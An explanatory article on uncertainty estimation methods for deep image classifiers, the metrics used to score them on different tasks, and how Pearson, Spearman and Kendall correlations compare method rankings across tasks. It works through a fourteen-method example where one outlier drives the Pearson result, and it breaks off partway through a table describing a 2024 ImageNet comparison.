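# Does the best uncertainty estimation method for a deep classifier depend on the task?

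## What are uncertainty estimates used for, and how is each use scored?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, often images, into a fixed list of classes. Its last step, the softmax function, turns one raw number per class (a logit) into a probability, so a photo of an animal might come out as 70% cat, 15% dog and 15% fox. Uncertainty estimation methods try to measure how far a user should trust each output. A hospital may want to use these estimates to send doubtful scans to a radiologist, while a firm with a small labelling budget may want to know which pictures are worth paying to label. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, and they compare them on a small set of standard tasks, each a stand-in for some practical use. If one method performed best on all the tasks, a practitioner could use it for everything, but otherwise the choice of method depends on the use.

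### From class probabilities to one number

Nearly every task needs a single number per input, the uncertainty score, where higher means less certain. The simplest score is one minus the top probability, which gives 0.30 for the animal above. Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation*, used it as the cheap baseline that any more elaborate method ought to beat at spotting errors. The other common choice is entropy, which depends on all the probabilities and not just the largest:

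$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when every class has the same share.

These two scores can rank the same inputs differently, even when both are computed from the same network's probabilities. If the network gives a second photo probabilities of 60% cat, 40% dog and 0% fox, that photo is more uncertain than the first by one minus the top probability (0.40 against 0.30) but less uncertain by entropy (0.97 bits against 1.18).

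### The methods

The softmax baseline is a single network, trained in the usual way, whose probabilities the user takes without adjustment. Temperature scaling divides all of that network's logits by one number, the temperature, which the developer picks on held-out data. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The top class doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

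Many other methods produce several predictions per input. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their outputs. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) reports that ensembles commonly use five networks, which require five times the computing resources of one. Some variants reduce this by sharing weights or a training run. Shallow ensembles share everything except the output layer, snapshot ensembles save copies of one network during a single training run, and BatchEnsemble creates its members by making small multiplicative changes to shared weights. According to the survey, the members of such ensembles often make very similar predictions.

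Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. MC dropout also does this at test time and passes each input through the network many times, so the predictions vary. The Laplace approximation and SWAG both place a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights and sample networks from it. Laplace sets the width of the Gaussian from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, usually in the last layer only. SWAG sets it from the spread of the weights that the optimizer passes through late in training.

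Evidential networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors, in a single pass, so they don't need sampling. Large parameters mean a narrow distribution. EDL and PostNet appear most often in benchmarks.

Feature-density methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis method fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and computes the input's distance to the nearest one. DDU fits a similar mixture of Gaussians to the last hidden layer and keeps the softmax entropy as a separate score for ambiguous inputs. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a version of the Mahalanobis method that the developer must tune on a sample containing unfamiliar inputs. None of the other eighteen methods in the comparison needs such a sample.

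A few other methods don't belong to any of these families. SNGP replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance should grow with distance from the training data. Some networks have an extra output trained to predict the network's loss or the probability that its answer is right. Credal methods output a set of candidate probability vectors without assigning weights to them.

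### Aggregators, and two kinds of uncertainty

For a single input, an ensemble or a dropout network produces a collection of probability vectors, called a second-order distribution because it is a distribution over distributions. An aggregator is the formula that reduces this collection to one score. It can average the vectors and then take either the entropy of the average or one minus its top probability. It can also average the entropies of the individual vectors, or measure how much the vectors differ from each other. Mucsányi and colleagues tried fourteen aggregators and, for most of their comparisons, used the one that worked best for each method on each task. A published result for "deep ensembles" therefore also depends on the aggregator, so it is worth checking which one was used.

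Several aggregators come from an attempt to split uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to ambiguity or noise in the data. For example, a photo so blurred that it could show a cat or a small dog stays ambiguous no matter how many other photos the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty is due to the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Total uncertainty combines the two. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split is a modelling convention, not a property of the data, because the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the input features.

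The standard way to compute the split uses entropy. For an ensemble of $M$ members with probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the number of bits that knowing one would reveal about the other. In practice, people compute it by taking the entropy of the members' average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their individual predictions.

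Suppose an ensemble of two networks classifies photos as cats or dogs. For a blurred photo, both networks output 50% cat. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is 0. For a sharp photo of a rare breed, one network outputs 90% cat and the other 10% cat. The average is again 50% and the total 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are the epistemic part, also called the mutual information. A user who saw only the total could not distinguish the blurred photo from the rare breed.

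If the two networks output 60% and 40% cat, they still favour different animals, but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg review the criticism that the formula gives a low epistemic value when members conflict but each member's prediction is spread across the classes.

By convention, researchers use total uncertainty to detect errors and its epistemic part to detect unfamiliar inputs. This is a reasonable default, but Mucsányi and colleagues found that the aggregator theory recommends often does not perform best.

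### Catching errors and abstaining

Bouvier and colleagues complained in 2022 that papers proposing uncertainty methods did not share an evaluation protocol. Some papers reported calibration, others reported how well the method detected unfamiliar inputs, and others showed only that uncertainty rose when it should. They proposed starting from the things a practitioner would do with an uncertainty score and choosing a metric for each. Later benchmarks do much the same with a slightly different list of tasks.

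An invented example with six predictions shows how several of the metrics behave. A classifier labels six images and gets four right. Methods A and B don't change the predicted classes and differ only in the confidence they assign to each prediction, which is one minus the uncertainty score.

| Image | Prediction | Confidence, method A | Confidence, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.78 |
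| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Correctness prediction helps a user decide which answers to double-check. A good uncertainty score is higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, and the metric is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Perfect scores get 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average. The six predictions contain eight pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. Method A orders all eight correctly, for an AUROC of 1.00. Method B gives lower uncertainty to its wrong prediction for image 5 than to its right predictions for images 3 and 4, so it orders six of the eight pairs correctly, for an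 AUROC of 0.75.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If all of A's confidences were squeezed into the range from 0.50 to 0.51 without reordering, its AUROC would still be 1.00. Many methods change the predictions as well as the scores, so each method is tested on its own set of errors, and some sets are easier to detect than others. For this reason, Bouvier and colleagues treat results on error-based tasks as comparable only between scores for the same underlying model.

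In selective prediction, the user acts on the classifier's more certain answers and drops the most uncertain inputs or passes them to an expert. Coverage is the fraction of inputs kept. The metric is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which plots the accuracy of the kept answers against coverage, and higher is better. Other papers plot risk, the average loss on the kept answers, for which a lower area is better. For the six images, we measure accuracy on the most confident prediction, then on the top two, and so on up to all six. Method A's accuracies are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.80 and 0.67, which average 0.91. Method B's are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.67, which average 0.81.

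The raw area is a seriously flawed measure of uncertainty quality because it also depends on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with accuracy $a$ and a perfect uncertainty score gets an area of $a(1 - \ln a)$, which is about 0.91 at 60% accuracy. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets a larger area, 0.95, even if its uncertainty score is completely random.

Normalized areas are meant to remove this effect. The version in Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compares the area under a method's risk-coverage curve with two reference areas for the same classifier:

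$$\text{normalized area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{area}_{\text{best}}}{\text{area}_{\text{random}} - \text{area}_{\text{best}}}$$

The best possible ordering gets 0 and a random ordering gets 1, so lower is better. Method A gets 0 because it puts both errors last, and Method B gets 0.40. Other normalizations exist, but they are not interchangeable. Mucsányi and colleagues computed two of them on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in a thousand classes, and got quite different rankings of the methods.

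### Getting the probabilities right

Sometimes an ordering is not enough. A doctor who weighs the risk of an operation against a 10% chance of disease needs the 10% to be about right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of all the predictions with a confidence near 0.8, about 80% should be correct. The usual metric is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of predictions $n_b$ in it:

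$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

The ranking of A and B reverses on ECE, computed here with bins of width 0.2. All of method A's confidences fall between 0.8 and 1.0 and average 0.962, but its accuracy is 0.667, so its ECE is 0.295, which is very poor. Method B puts four predictions between 0.6 and 0.8, with an average confidence of 0.75, and three of the four are right. It puts the other two between 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.50, and one of the two is right. Its ECE is therefore 0. Method A is better at finding errors, while B is better at giving probabilities that match its accuracy, even though both make the same predictions on the same images.

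Subtracting 0.295 from each of A's confidences puts them all in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8, with an average of 0.667. The ECE drops to 0, and the AUROC stays at 1.00 because the order has not changed. Temperature scaling works in roughly the same way. It keeps the order of the inputs exactly with two classes, but can change it slightly with more. Mucsányi and colleagues found a similar result with real networks. On ImageNet, temperature scaling and Laplace were far better than the softmax baseline on ECE, but no better on correctness AUROC.

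ECE has two well-known faults. First, it depends on the bins. With bins of width 0.1, images 4 and 6 fall in separate bins, and method B's ECE rises from 0 to 0.16 although its confidences are unchanged. Second, it doesn't penalize an uninformative score. A method that gave all six predictions a confidence of 0.667 would have an ECE of 0 but would not help find the two errors.

Proper scoring rules avoid both faults. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Both can also score the full vector of class probabilities. Lower is better for each, although some papers flip the sign of the log score. Gillis and Trappenberg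 note that these scores depend on both calibration and sharpness, which is how far the confidences move away from the average. The uninformative 0.667 gets a Brier score of 0.22, a little worse than method B.

| Metric | Better | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness AUROC | higher | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Area under accuracy-coverage curve | higher | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Normalized area | lower | 0 | 0.40 |
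| ECE, bins of width 0.2 | lower | 0.295 | 0 |
| Brier score | lower | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Log score (natural logarithm) | lower | 0.93 | 0.58 |

Calibration metrics also restrict the choice of aggregator, because they require a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the chance that the prediction is correct. Entropy isn't such a number, so Mucsányi and colleagues kept only the three aggregators based on the highest class probability when they compared results across metrics.

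### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones

A classifier trained on animals will assign any picture to one of its animal classes, even a picture of a truck. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separates inputs unlike the training data from inputs like it, so that the user can set the unfamiliar ones aside. The metric is again the AUROC, where higher is better, but each pair now has one unfamiliar and one familiar input. The score doesn't depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct. Some benchmarks also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection, where lower is better. This is the share of familiar inputs that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

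What counts as unfamiliar varies between papers. Mucsányi and colleagues mix equal numbers of ordinary and artificially corrupted ImageNet photos. The corruptions are mild, but strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy by 27%. The benchmark and software package *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) instead uses other collections of images, sorted into "near" sets that resemble ImageNet and "far" sets such as close-ups of textures. The term OOD covers both a damaged photo of a known class and a clean photo of something else, and there's no obvious reason why one method should be best at detecting both.

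Researchers often treat OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty, because inputs from outside the training data are the clearest case of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. They test aleatoric uncertainty against disagreement among human annotators. If annotators disagree about an image, it is presumably ambiguous, and taking a better photo may help more than training a better network. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. The shares of annotators who chose each label form the annotator distribution, which Hofman and colleagues call a reasonable proxy for the true label probabilities. The metric is the rank correlation, across images, between a method's uncertainty scores and the entropy of the annotator distributions. It is 1 when the two put the images in the same order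 and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

In practice, no method can reach 1, because annotators are unanimous on many images, so the entropies of those images tie at zero, and a continuous score can't reproduce the ties. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the best achievable value is unknown. They also report the AUROC for a cruder version of the task, in which images with some disagreement only have to score higher than images with none.

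### Choosing what to label

Practitioners use active learning when they have plenty of unlabelled data but can't label it all. They train a model on a small labelled set, score the unlabelled inputs by uncertainty, get labels for the most uncertain ones, retrain, and repeat. In Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network starts with 1,000 labelled images and gets 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The accuracy-budget curve plots test accuracy against the number of labels. The metric is the area under this curve, rescaled by the range of budgets, and higher is better.

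In this task, the uncertainty score affects the result only through the training of later networks, whereas the other metrics evaluate scores for the network that produced them. The area also depends on how well those later networks predict, whatever images they train on, so a deep ensemble might score higher because an average of several networks is more accurate than one. To check for this, Hofman and colleagues ran each method again with randomly chosen images. They attribute most of the ensembles' lead on CIFAR-10 to better prediction rather than a better choice of images to label.

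## How do you measure whether two tasks rank the methods alike?

Each metric gives every method one number, such as method B's correctness AUROC of 0.75. To find out whether two tasks favour the same methods, researchers collect these numbers for many methods and calculate the correlation between the two tasks. The result can depend heavily on the choice of correlation coefficient. For one published table of fourteen methods, the Pearson correlation between two tasks is 0.94 and the Spearman correlation is 0.18.

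### From a table of results to a correlation matrix

The calculation starts from a table with one row per method and one column per metric. High values are good for some metrics, such as AUROC, and bad for others, such as ECE, so the researcher first multiplies every lower-is-better column by −1. A positive correlation then means that methods that do well on one metric tend to do well on the other. Without this step, two tasks that rank the methods identically could have a rank correlation of −1. Taking reciprocals (1 divided by the ECE) would also reverse the direction, but it stretches the gaps between the best methods, which changes the Pearson correlation.

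Next, the researcher calculates one coefficient for each pair of columns and arranges the results in a correlation matrix, a grid with the metrics along both sides. The cell where the ECE row meets the OOD column holds the correlation between ECE and OOD AUROC. The grid is symmetric, so eight metrics give 28 different correlations and thirteen give 78. The diagonal normally contains only 1s, because every metric agrees perfectly with itself. Paplhám and colleagues instead fill it with the correlation between two training runs on the same task, which is more useful because it gives some idea of how much agreement to hope for between different tasks.

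Mucsányi and colleagues made one row for each combination of a method and an aggregator, using the three aggregators whose output can serve as a probability, so a deep ensemble appears several times in their table. The matrix therefore reflects the choice of aggregator as well as method. But rows that share a trained network are not independent, so the number of rows overstates the number of methods.

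They calculated both Pearson and Spearman correlations for every pair of metrics. Their appendix describes both as correlations between rankings. That can't be quite right, because the Pearson correlation of two rankings is the Spearman correlation, and the two matrices they print are different. Presumably the Pearson matrix uses the metric values themselves, as the main text suggests.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

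Suppose that method $i$ gets the result $x_i$ on one metric and $y_i$ on another, and that the averages over all $n$ methods are $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \bar y)^2}}$$

Each term in the numerator multiplies a method's difference from the average on one metric by its difference from the average on the other. The product is positive if the method is above average on both or below average on both. The denominator rescales the sum to lie between −1 and 1. The result is 1 if the methods lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no linear trend.

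Pearson correlation ignores the units and overall level of each metric, so adding 0.1 to every AUROC or doubling every ECE doesn't change it. It can therefore be 1 even if every method is nearly useless at one of the tasks, as long as the methods that do best there are also the best at the other. But it does depend on the size of the gaps between methods. *MedGUIDE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical decisions by language models, recommends Pearson where the relationship should be roughly linear, so that every 10-point gain on one test goes with, say, an 8-point gain on the other. Uncertainty metrics often aren't related this way. For example, AUROC can't rise above 1, while a single confident mistake can make the log score arbitrarily bad.

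The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks. The best method on each metric gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation is 1 when both tasks rank the methods in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. It uses only the ranks, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5, and replacing a metric by its logarithm or square root makes no difference. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which compares predicted with actual test scores of language models, reports rank correlations because they don't depend on the raw scores. Some methods tie exactly. For example, temperature scaling always has the same accuracy as the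 network it adjusts. Tied methods share the average of the ranks they occupy, and the researcher must then use the longer formula, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

Kendall's tau also uses only the order, but it counts pairs of methods. A pair is concordant if both metrics prefer the same method and discordant if they prefer different ones:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

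Tau is the easiest of the three to interpret. If there are no ties, the two metrics agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of all pairs, so a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as two random orders would on average. *Benchmark^2* (2026) used tau to compare tests of language models and found 0.88 between two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AMC 22-24, which means they agreed on 94% of pairs. Two harder sets, OlympiadBench and OmniMath, reached 0.99, so two tests of much the same skill can put models in almost the same order.

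Kendall's W condenses any number of rankings into one figure. If $m$ tasks each rank the same $n$ methods, and $R_i$ is the sum of method $i$'s ranks over all the tasks, with average $\bar R$, then

$$W = \frac{S}{S_{\max}}, \qquad S = \sum_{i} (R_i - \bar R)^2, \qquad S_{\max} = \frac{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}{12}$$

$S$ measures how widely the rank sums spread, and $S_{\max}$ is its largest possible value. If all tasks agree, the best method has a very low rank sum, the worst has a very high one, and W is 1. If they disagree, a method's good ranks on some tasks offset its bad ranks on others, so the sums are closer together.

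W is easy to misread when there are few tasks, because random rankings on m tasks have an expected W of about 1/m, as *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which uses W to check whether different test settings rank language models alike, instead equates a W of 0 with essentially random rankings. With two tasks, W is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, so unrelated rankings get about 0.5 and only exactly reversed rankings get 0. A Spearman correlation of 0.18 gives a W of 0.59, which looks like much stronger agreement.

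W also doesn't show which tasks disagree. Suppose calibration and abstaining rank the methods identically, as do OOD detection and active learning, but the two rankings are uncorrelated. W is then 0.5, the same as if every pair of the four tasks had a Spearman correlation of 0.33. The practical advice would differ, because in the first case two methods would be enough for all four tasks. A matrix of pairwise correlations is therefore more informative than W about which tasks can share a method.

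### Correlation across methods or across images

Papers on uncertainty also report another correlation, and readers can easily confuse the two because both often go by the name "rank correlation".

| | Across methods | Across images |
|---|---|---|
| One data point | a method | an image |
| Its two values | the method's results on two tasks | two uncertainty scores that one method gives the image |
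| Data points for CIFAR-10H in Paplhám and colleagues | 14 | 10,000 |
| Question | Do two tasks favour the same methods? | Do two scores of one method order the images alike? |

The between-task correlation is calculated across methods. A correlation across images usually appears in discussions of whether a method can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both. On ImageNet, they used the entropy formula to split the uncertainty of each of the twelve methods that produce a distribution of predictions. For every method, the aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 across images.

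A task for aleatoric uncertainty and a task for epistemic uncertainty can rank the methods differently even when a method's aleatoric and epistemic scores are highly correlated. In Paplhám and colleagues' comparison, the evidential network's two scores have a rank correlation of 0.999 across images, so it hardly matters which one the user picks for a given task. Yet the network ranks first of fourteen on one task and fifth on another, both with the epistemic score. The correlation across images compares two scores within one method and doesn't measure how that method compares with the others.

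The reverse can also happen. Suppose every method outputs one score for ambiguity and a nearly unrelated one for unfamiliarity, and networks with better internal features produce better scores of both kinds. The correlation between the two scores across images would then be close to 0 for every method, while the correlation between performance on the two tasks across methods would be close to 1.

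The metric for the aleatoric task is itself a correlation, across images, between a method's uncertainty scores and annotator disagreement. Its value goes into the method's row of the table like any AUROC and counts as one data point in the between-task correlation.

Machine translation researchers face the same distinction when they test whether automatic scoring formulas agree with human judges. *MetaMetrics* (2024) reports a system-level correlation, computed from one average score per translation system, and a segment-level correlation, computed from one score for every translated segment from every system. The two levels can give opposite impressions. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes system-level results in which the formulas agreed less with humans when only the best systems were compared, and sentence-level results in which the formulas distinguished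 among good translations better than among bad ones.

### One outlier among fourteen methods

The gap between 0.94 and 0.18 comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment of Paplhám and colleagues. In the regret task, the user keeps the least uncertain inputs and wants their average regret to be low. Regret is how much a classifier's expected loss on an input exceeds that of the best possible prediction. The metric is the normalized area under the regret-coverage curve, with the log score as the loss and 1 again meaning a random ordering. The other task, near-OOD detection, is to tell CIFAR-10 photos from those of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Every method uses its epistemic score on both tasks.

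DropConnect switches off random weights instead of random units, MFVI learns a separate Gaussian for each weight, and the members of SubEnsemble share part of the network. NatPN, like PostNet, outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. Each percentage for MC dropout is the share of units it switches off.

| Method | Near-OOD AUROC (higher is better) | Rank | Regret area (lower is better) | Rank | Squared rank difference |
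|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 1 | 0.478 | 8 | 49 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 2 | 0.438 | 5 | 9 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.875 | 3 | 0.457 | 6 | 9 |
| Laplace | 0.872 | 4 | 0.476 | 7 | 9 |
| Evidential | 0.861 | 5 | 0.153 | 1 | 16 |
| PostNet | 0.837 | 6 | 0.576 | 13 | 49 |
| MC dropout, 50% | 0.837 | 7 | 0.557 | 12 | 25 |
| MC dropout, 10% | 0.834 | 8 | 0.540 | 10 | 4 |
| MFVI | 0.831 | 9 | 0.375 | 4 | 25 |
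| DropConnect | 0.827 | 10 | 0.552 | 11 | 1 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 11 | 0.246 | 2 | 81 |
| SNGP | 0.816 | 12 | 0.370 | 3 | 81 |
| SubEnsemble | 0.815 | 13 | 0.503 | 9 | 16 |
| NatPN | 0.256 | 14 | 1.858 | 14 | 0 |

The squared rank differences sum to 374, so the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 374}{14 \times 195} = 0.18$$

Paplhám and colleagues report this value but not the other coefficients below, which are calculated from the rounded values and ranks in their table, with the sign of the regret area flipped.

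| Coefficient | All fourteen methods | Without NatPN |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Spearman | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.10 | −0.05 |

One method, NatPN, produces nearly all of the Pearson correlation. It is so far below average on both metrics that the product of its two distances from the mean makes up 93% of the numerator. On a scatter plot of near-OOD AUROC against the flipped regret area, the other thirteen methods cluster in the top right corner with no clear trend, and NatPN is alone in the bottom left. A single point that far away along the diagonal produces a high Pearson correlation even when the other points show no trend.

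NatPN's results are worse than random on both tasks. An AUROC of 0.256 means its epistemic score is usually higher for the familiar photo than for the unfamiliar one, and reversing the score would give 0.744. The network itself seems fine. When Paplhám and colleagues ordered the images by NatPN's total uncertainty instead, the regret area was 0.468, slightly better than the deep ensemble's 0.478 in the table. NatPN's epistemic and aleatoric scores have a rank correlation of −0.625 across images, while the other thirteen methods all have a positive correlation.

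I think it's reasonable to count NatPN, because its score runs backwards on both tasks, and that is a real form of agreement. But it doesn't much help someone choosing among the thirteen methods that work. The two tasks order 37 of the 78 pairs of those methods the same way, slightly fewer than the 39 expected by chance.

NatPN, the outlier, affects even the Spearman correlation. If thirteen methods have a Spearman correlation of 0, adding a fourteenth that ranks last on both tasks raises it to 0.20. The published 0.18 is therefore also a product of the outlier, although it is far less misleading than 0.94.

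Mathur and colleagues found the same thing in machine translation. For English to German, the scores of a formula called YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 systems, and −0.01 after they removed two outliers. An outlier can also lower the correlation. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one bad system, and the correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it.

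They flagged outliers with a rule based on medians, because an extreme value distorts the mean and standard deviation. The rule divides each system's distance from the median human rating by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and flags the system if the ratio exceeds 2.5. In the near-OOD column above, it flags only NatPN, with a ratio of about 19.5. In the regret column, it also flags the evidential network, for being unusually good. Removing both methods gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 and a Spearman correlation of −0.15, so the lack of agreement doesn't depend on where the outlier cutoff is set.

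Removing outliers can remove inconvenient evidence, though. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human ratings, because a system that humans and a formula rate very differently may reveal a fault in the formula. They also warned against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers.

### When to use which coefficient

Rank correlations have the opposite weakness, because they magnify tiny gaps. The annual translation competition whose data Mathur and colleagues analysed originally used Spearman, but many systems had almost equal scores, and the coefficient harshly penalized formulas that put them in a different order. In 2014 the organizers switched to Pearson, which is less sensitive to near-ties but more sensitive to outliers.

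Eight methods in the near-OOD column, from PostNet down to SubEnsemble, are nearly tied, with AUROCs between 0.815 and 0.837. If these eight swapped AUROCs so that their order matched their order on regret, the Spearman correlation would rise from 0.18 to 0.69, but Pearson would only rise from 0.94 to 0.95. Spearman therefore depends heavily on whether such small gaps are more than seed noise, while Pearson is barely affected.

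Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ when many methods score close together near the top of a scale. On CIFAR-10, where many methods do almost equally well, Mucsányi and colleagues found more high correlations between different groups of metrics with Spearman than with Pearson, and they attributed the difference to this saturation.

I'd use rank correlation when the question is which method to choose, since that depends on the order of the methods. Pearson is better when the size of an improvement matters and the scatter plot shows a roughly straight band. I'd calculate both, because a large difference between them is a sign of outliers, near-ties or a curved relationship. A scatter plot can usually show which of these is the cause, but the coefficients alone can't. Mathur and colleagues note that very different relationships can have the same correlation. A plot of fourteen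 labelled points takes up little space and would have shown readers not to trust the 0.94.

Another option is to compare methods in pairs instead of using a single coefficient. Mathur and colleagues later did this with translation systems. They tested whether each difference between two systems was statistically significant, then checked how often a formula's scores and the human judgments led to the same conclusion. This avoids penalizing a formula for how it orders two systems that humans can't tell apart.

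### What a correlation leaves out about the winner

A practitioner who will deploy only one method cares mostly about the top of the ranking. All the coefficients above describe the whole ranking, and a low value doesn't imply that the tasks have different winners. Suppose that one task ranks five methods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same methods 1, 5, 4, 3, 2. The rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, their squares sum to 20, and the Spearman correlation is

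$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{5 \times 24} = 0$$

The same method is nevertheless best on both tasks, and a user could pick it for both without a second thought.

A high Spearman correlation also doesn't imply that the same method is best on both tasks. If two tasks rank ten methods identically except that the top two swap places, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 0.99, but the best methods differ. The runner-up is then probably a fine choice, unless the gap between the top two is large, which can't be determined from ranks. It is more worrying if the best of fourteen methods on one task comes last on the other and the remaining thirteen keep their order, because the correlation is still 0.60, which many readers would call moderate agreement.

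*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* reports a measure called Winner Entropy alongside Kendall's W, on the grounds that the two capture different aspects of consistency. A simpler way to compare two tasks is to check how the winner on each task does on the other. In the table of fourteen methods, the deep ensemble wins at near-OOD detection but comes eighth on regret, with an area of 0.478 against the best 0.153. The evidential network wins on regret and comes fifth at near-OOD detection, only 0.041 AUROC below the best. Someone who needed one uncertainty score for both tasks would therefore lose much less with the evidential network than with the deep ensemble. A correlation between the two columns would not show this. Accuracy also matters to the choice, because the evidential network classifies 90.3% of the test images correctly and the deep ensemble 95.9%.

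It is also useful to compare the top few methods on each task. The top five for near-OOD detection and the top five for regret have two methods in common, DDU and the evidential network. Two random lists of five out of fourteen would share 1.8 on average, so the overlap here is close to chance, which largely agrees with the Spearman correlation.

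## What did the 2024 ImageNet comparison of nineteen methods find?

Mucsányi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether any method can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They ran nineteen methods on all the common tasks with the same underlying networks, which also let them check whether the same methods do best on every task. In their NeurIPS 2024 paper, they concluded that there is "no one-fits-all uncertainty estimate". Their task-by-task results support this conclusion better than their correlation matrix does.

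### The experiment

Twelve of the nineteen methods produce a distribution of predictions for each input. Eight are deep ensembles, shallow ensembles, MC dropout, Laplace, SWAG, SNGP and the evidential networks EDL and PostNet. GP is SNGP without spectral normalization, a constraint on the weights meant to stop the network from mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features. HET trains the network to predict a Gaussian over the logits for each input, and HET-XL does the same over the features just before the logits. HetClassNN also predicts a Gaussian over the logits and combines it with MC dropout.

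The other seven methods produce a single score. They are the softmax baseline, temperature scaling, Mahalanobis, DDU, DUQ (which measures an input's distance to the centre of each class in the network's feature space) and two networks with an extra output. One of these outputs predicts the network's loss, and the other the probability that the network's answer is right.

On ImageNet, every method started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained for another 50 passes through the data. The softmax baseline reached an accuracy of 78.5%. The ImageNet results cover eighteen methods because DUQ had memory and stability problems at this scale. On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues included all nineteen and trained a WideResNet 28-10 from scratch. They ran each method with five random seeds and reported the mean, minimum and maximum. The whole experiment took 1.5 years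 of computing time on a single graphics card.

Two details of the training could affect the comparison. An automated search chose each method's learning rate and weight decay to maximize correctness AUROC on held-out data. Tuning for only one of the tested tasks might reduce the differences between methods on that task and keep some methods from performing their best on the others. Also, because every ImageNet network started from the same pretrained weights, the five members of the deep ensemble differed only in their later training. Members with different starting weights would probably disagree more, so these results may understate how well such an ensemble can perform.

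The paper uses thirteen metrics, one of which is plain accuracy. It counts each metric as a task, but in this report's terms they cover about five tasks. The main correlation matrix contains eight of the metrics, and a larger matrix in the appendix contains all thirteen.

| Task | Metrics in the main matrix | Metrics added in the larger matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness prediction | AUROC, Brier score, log score | |
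| Calibration | ECE | |
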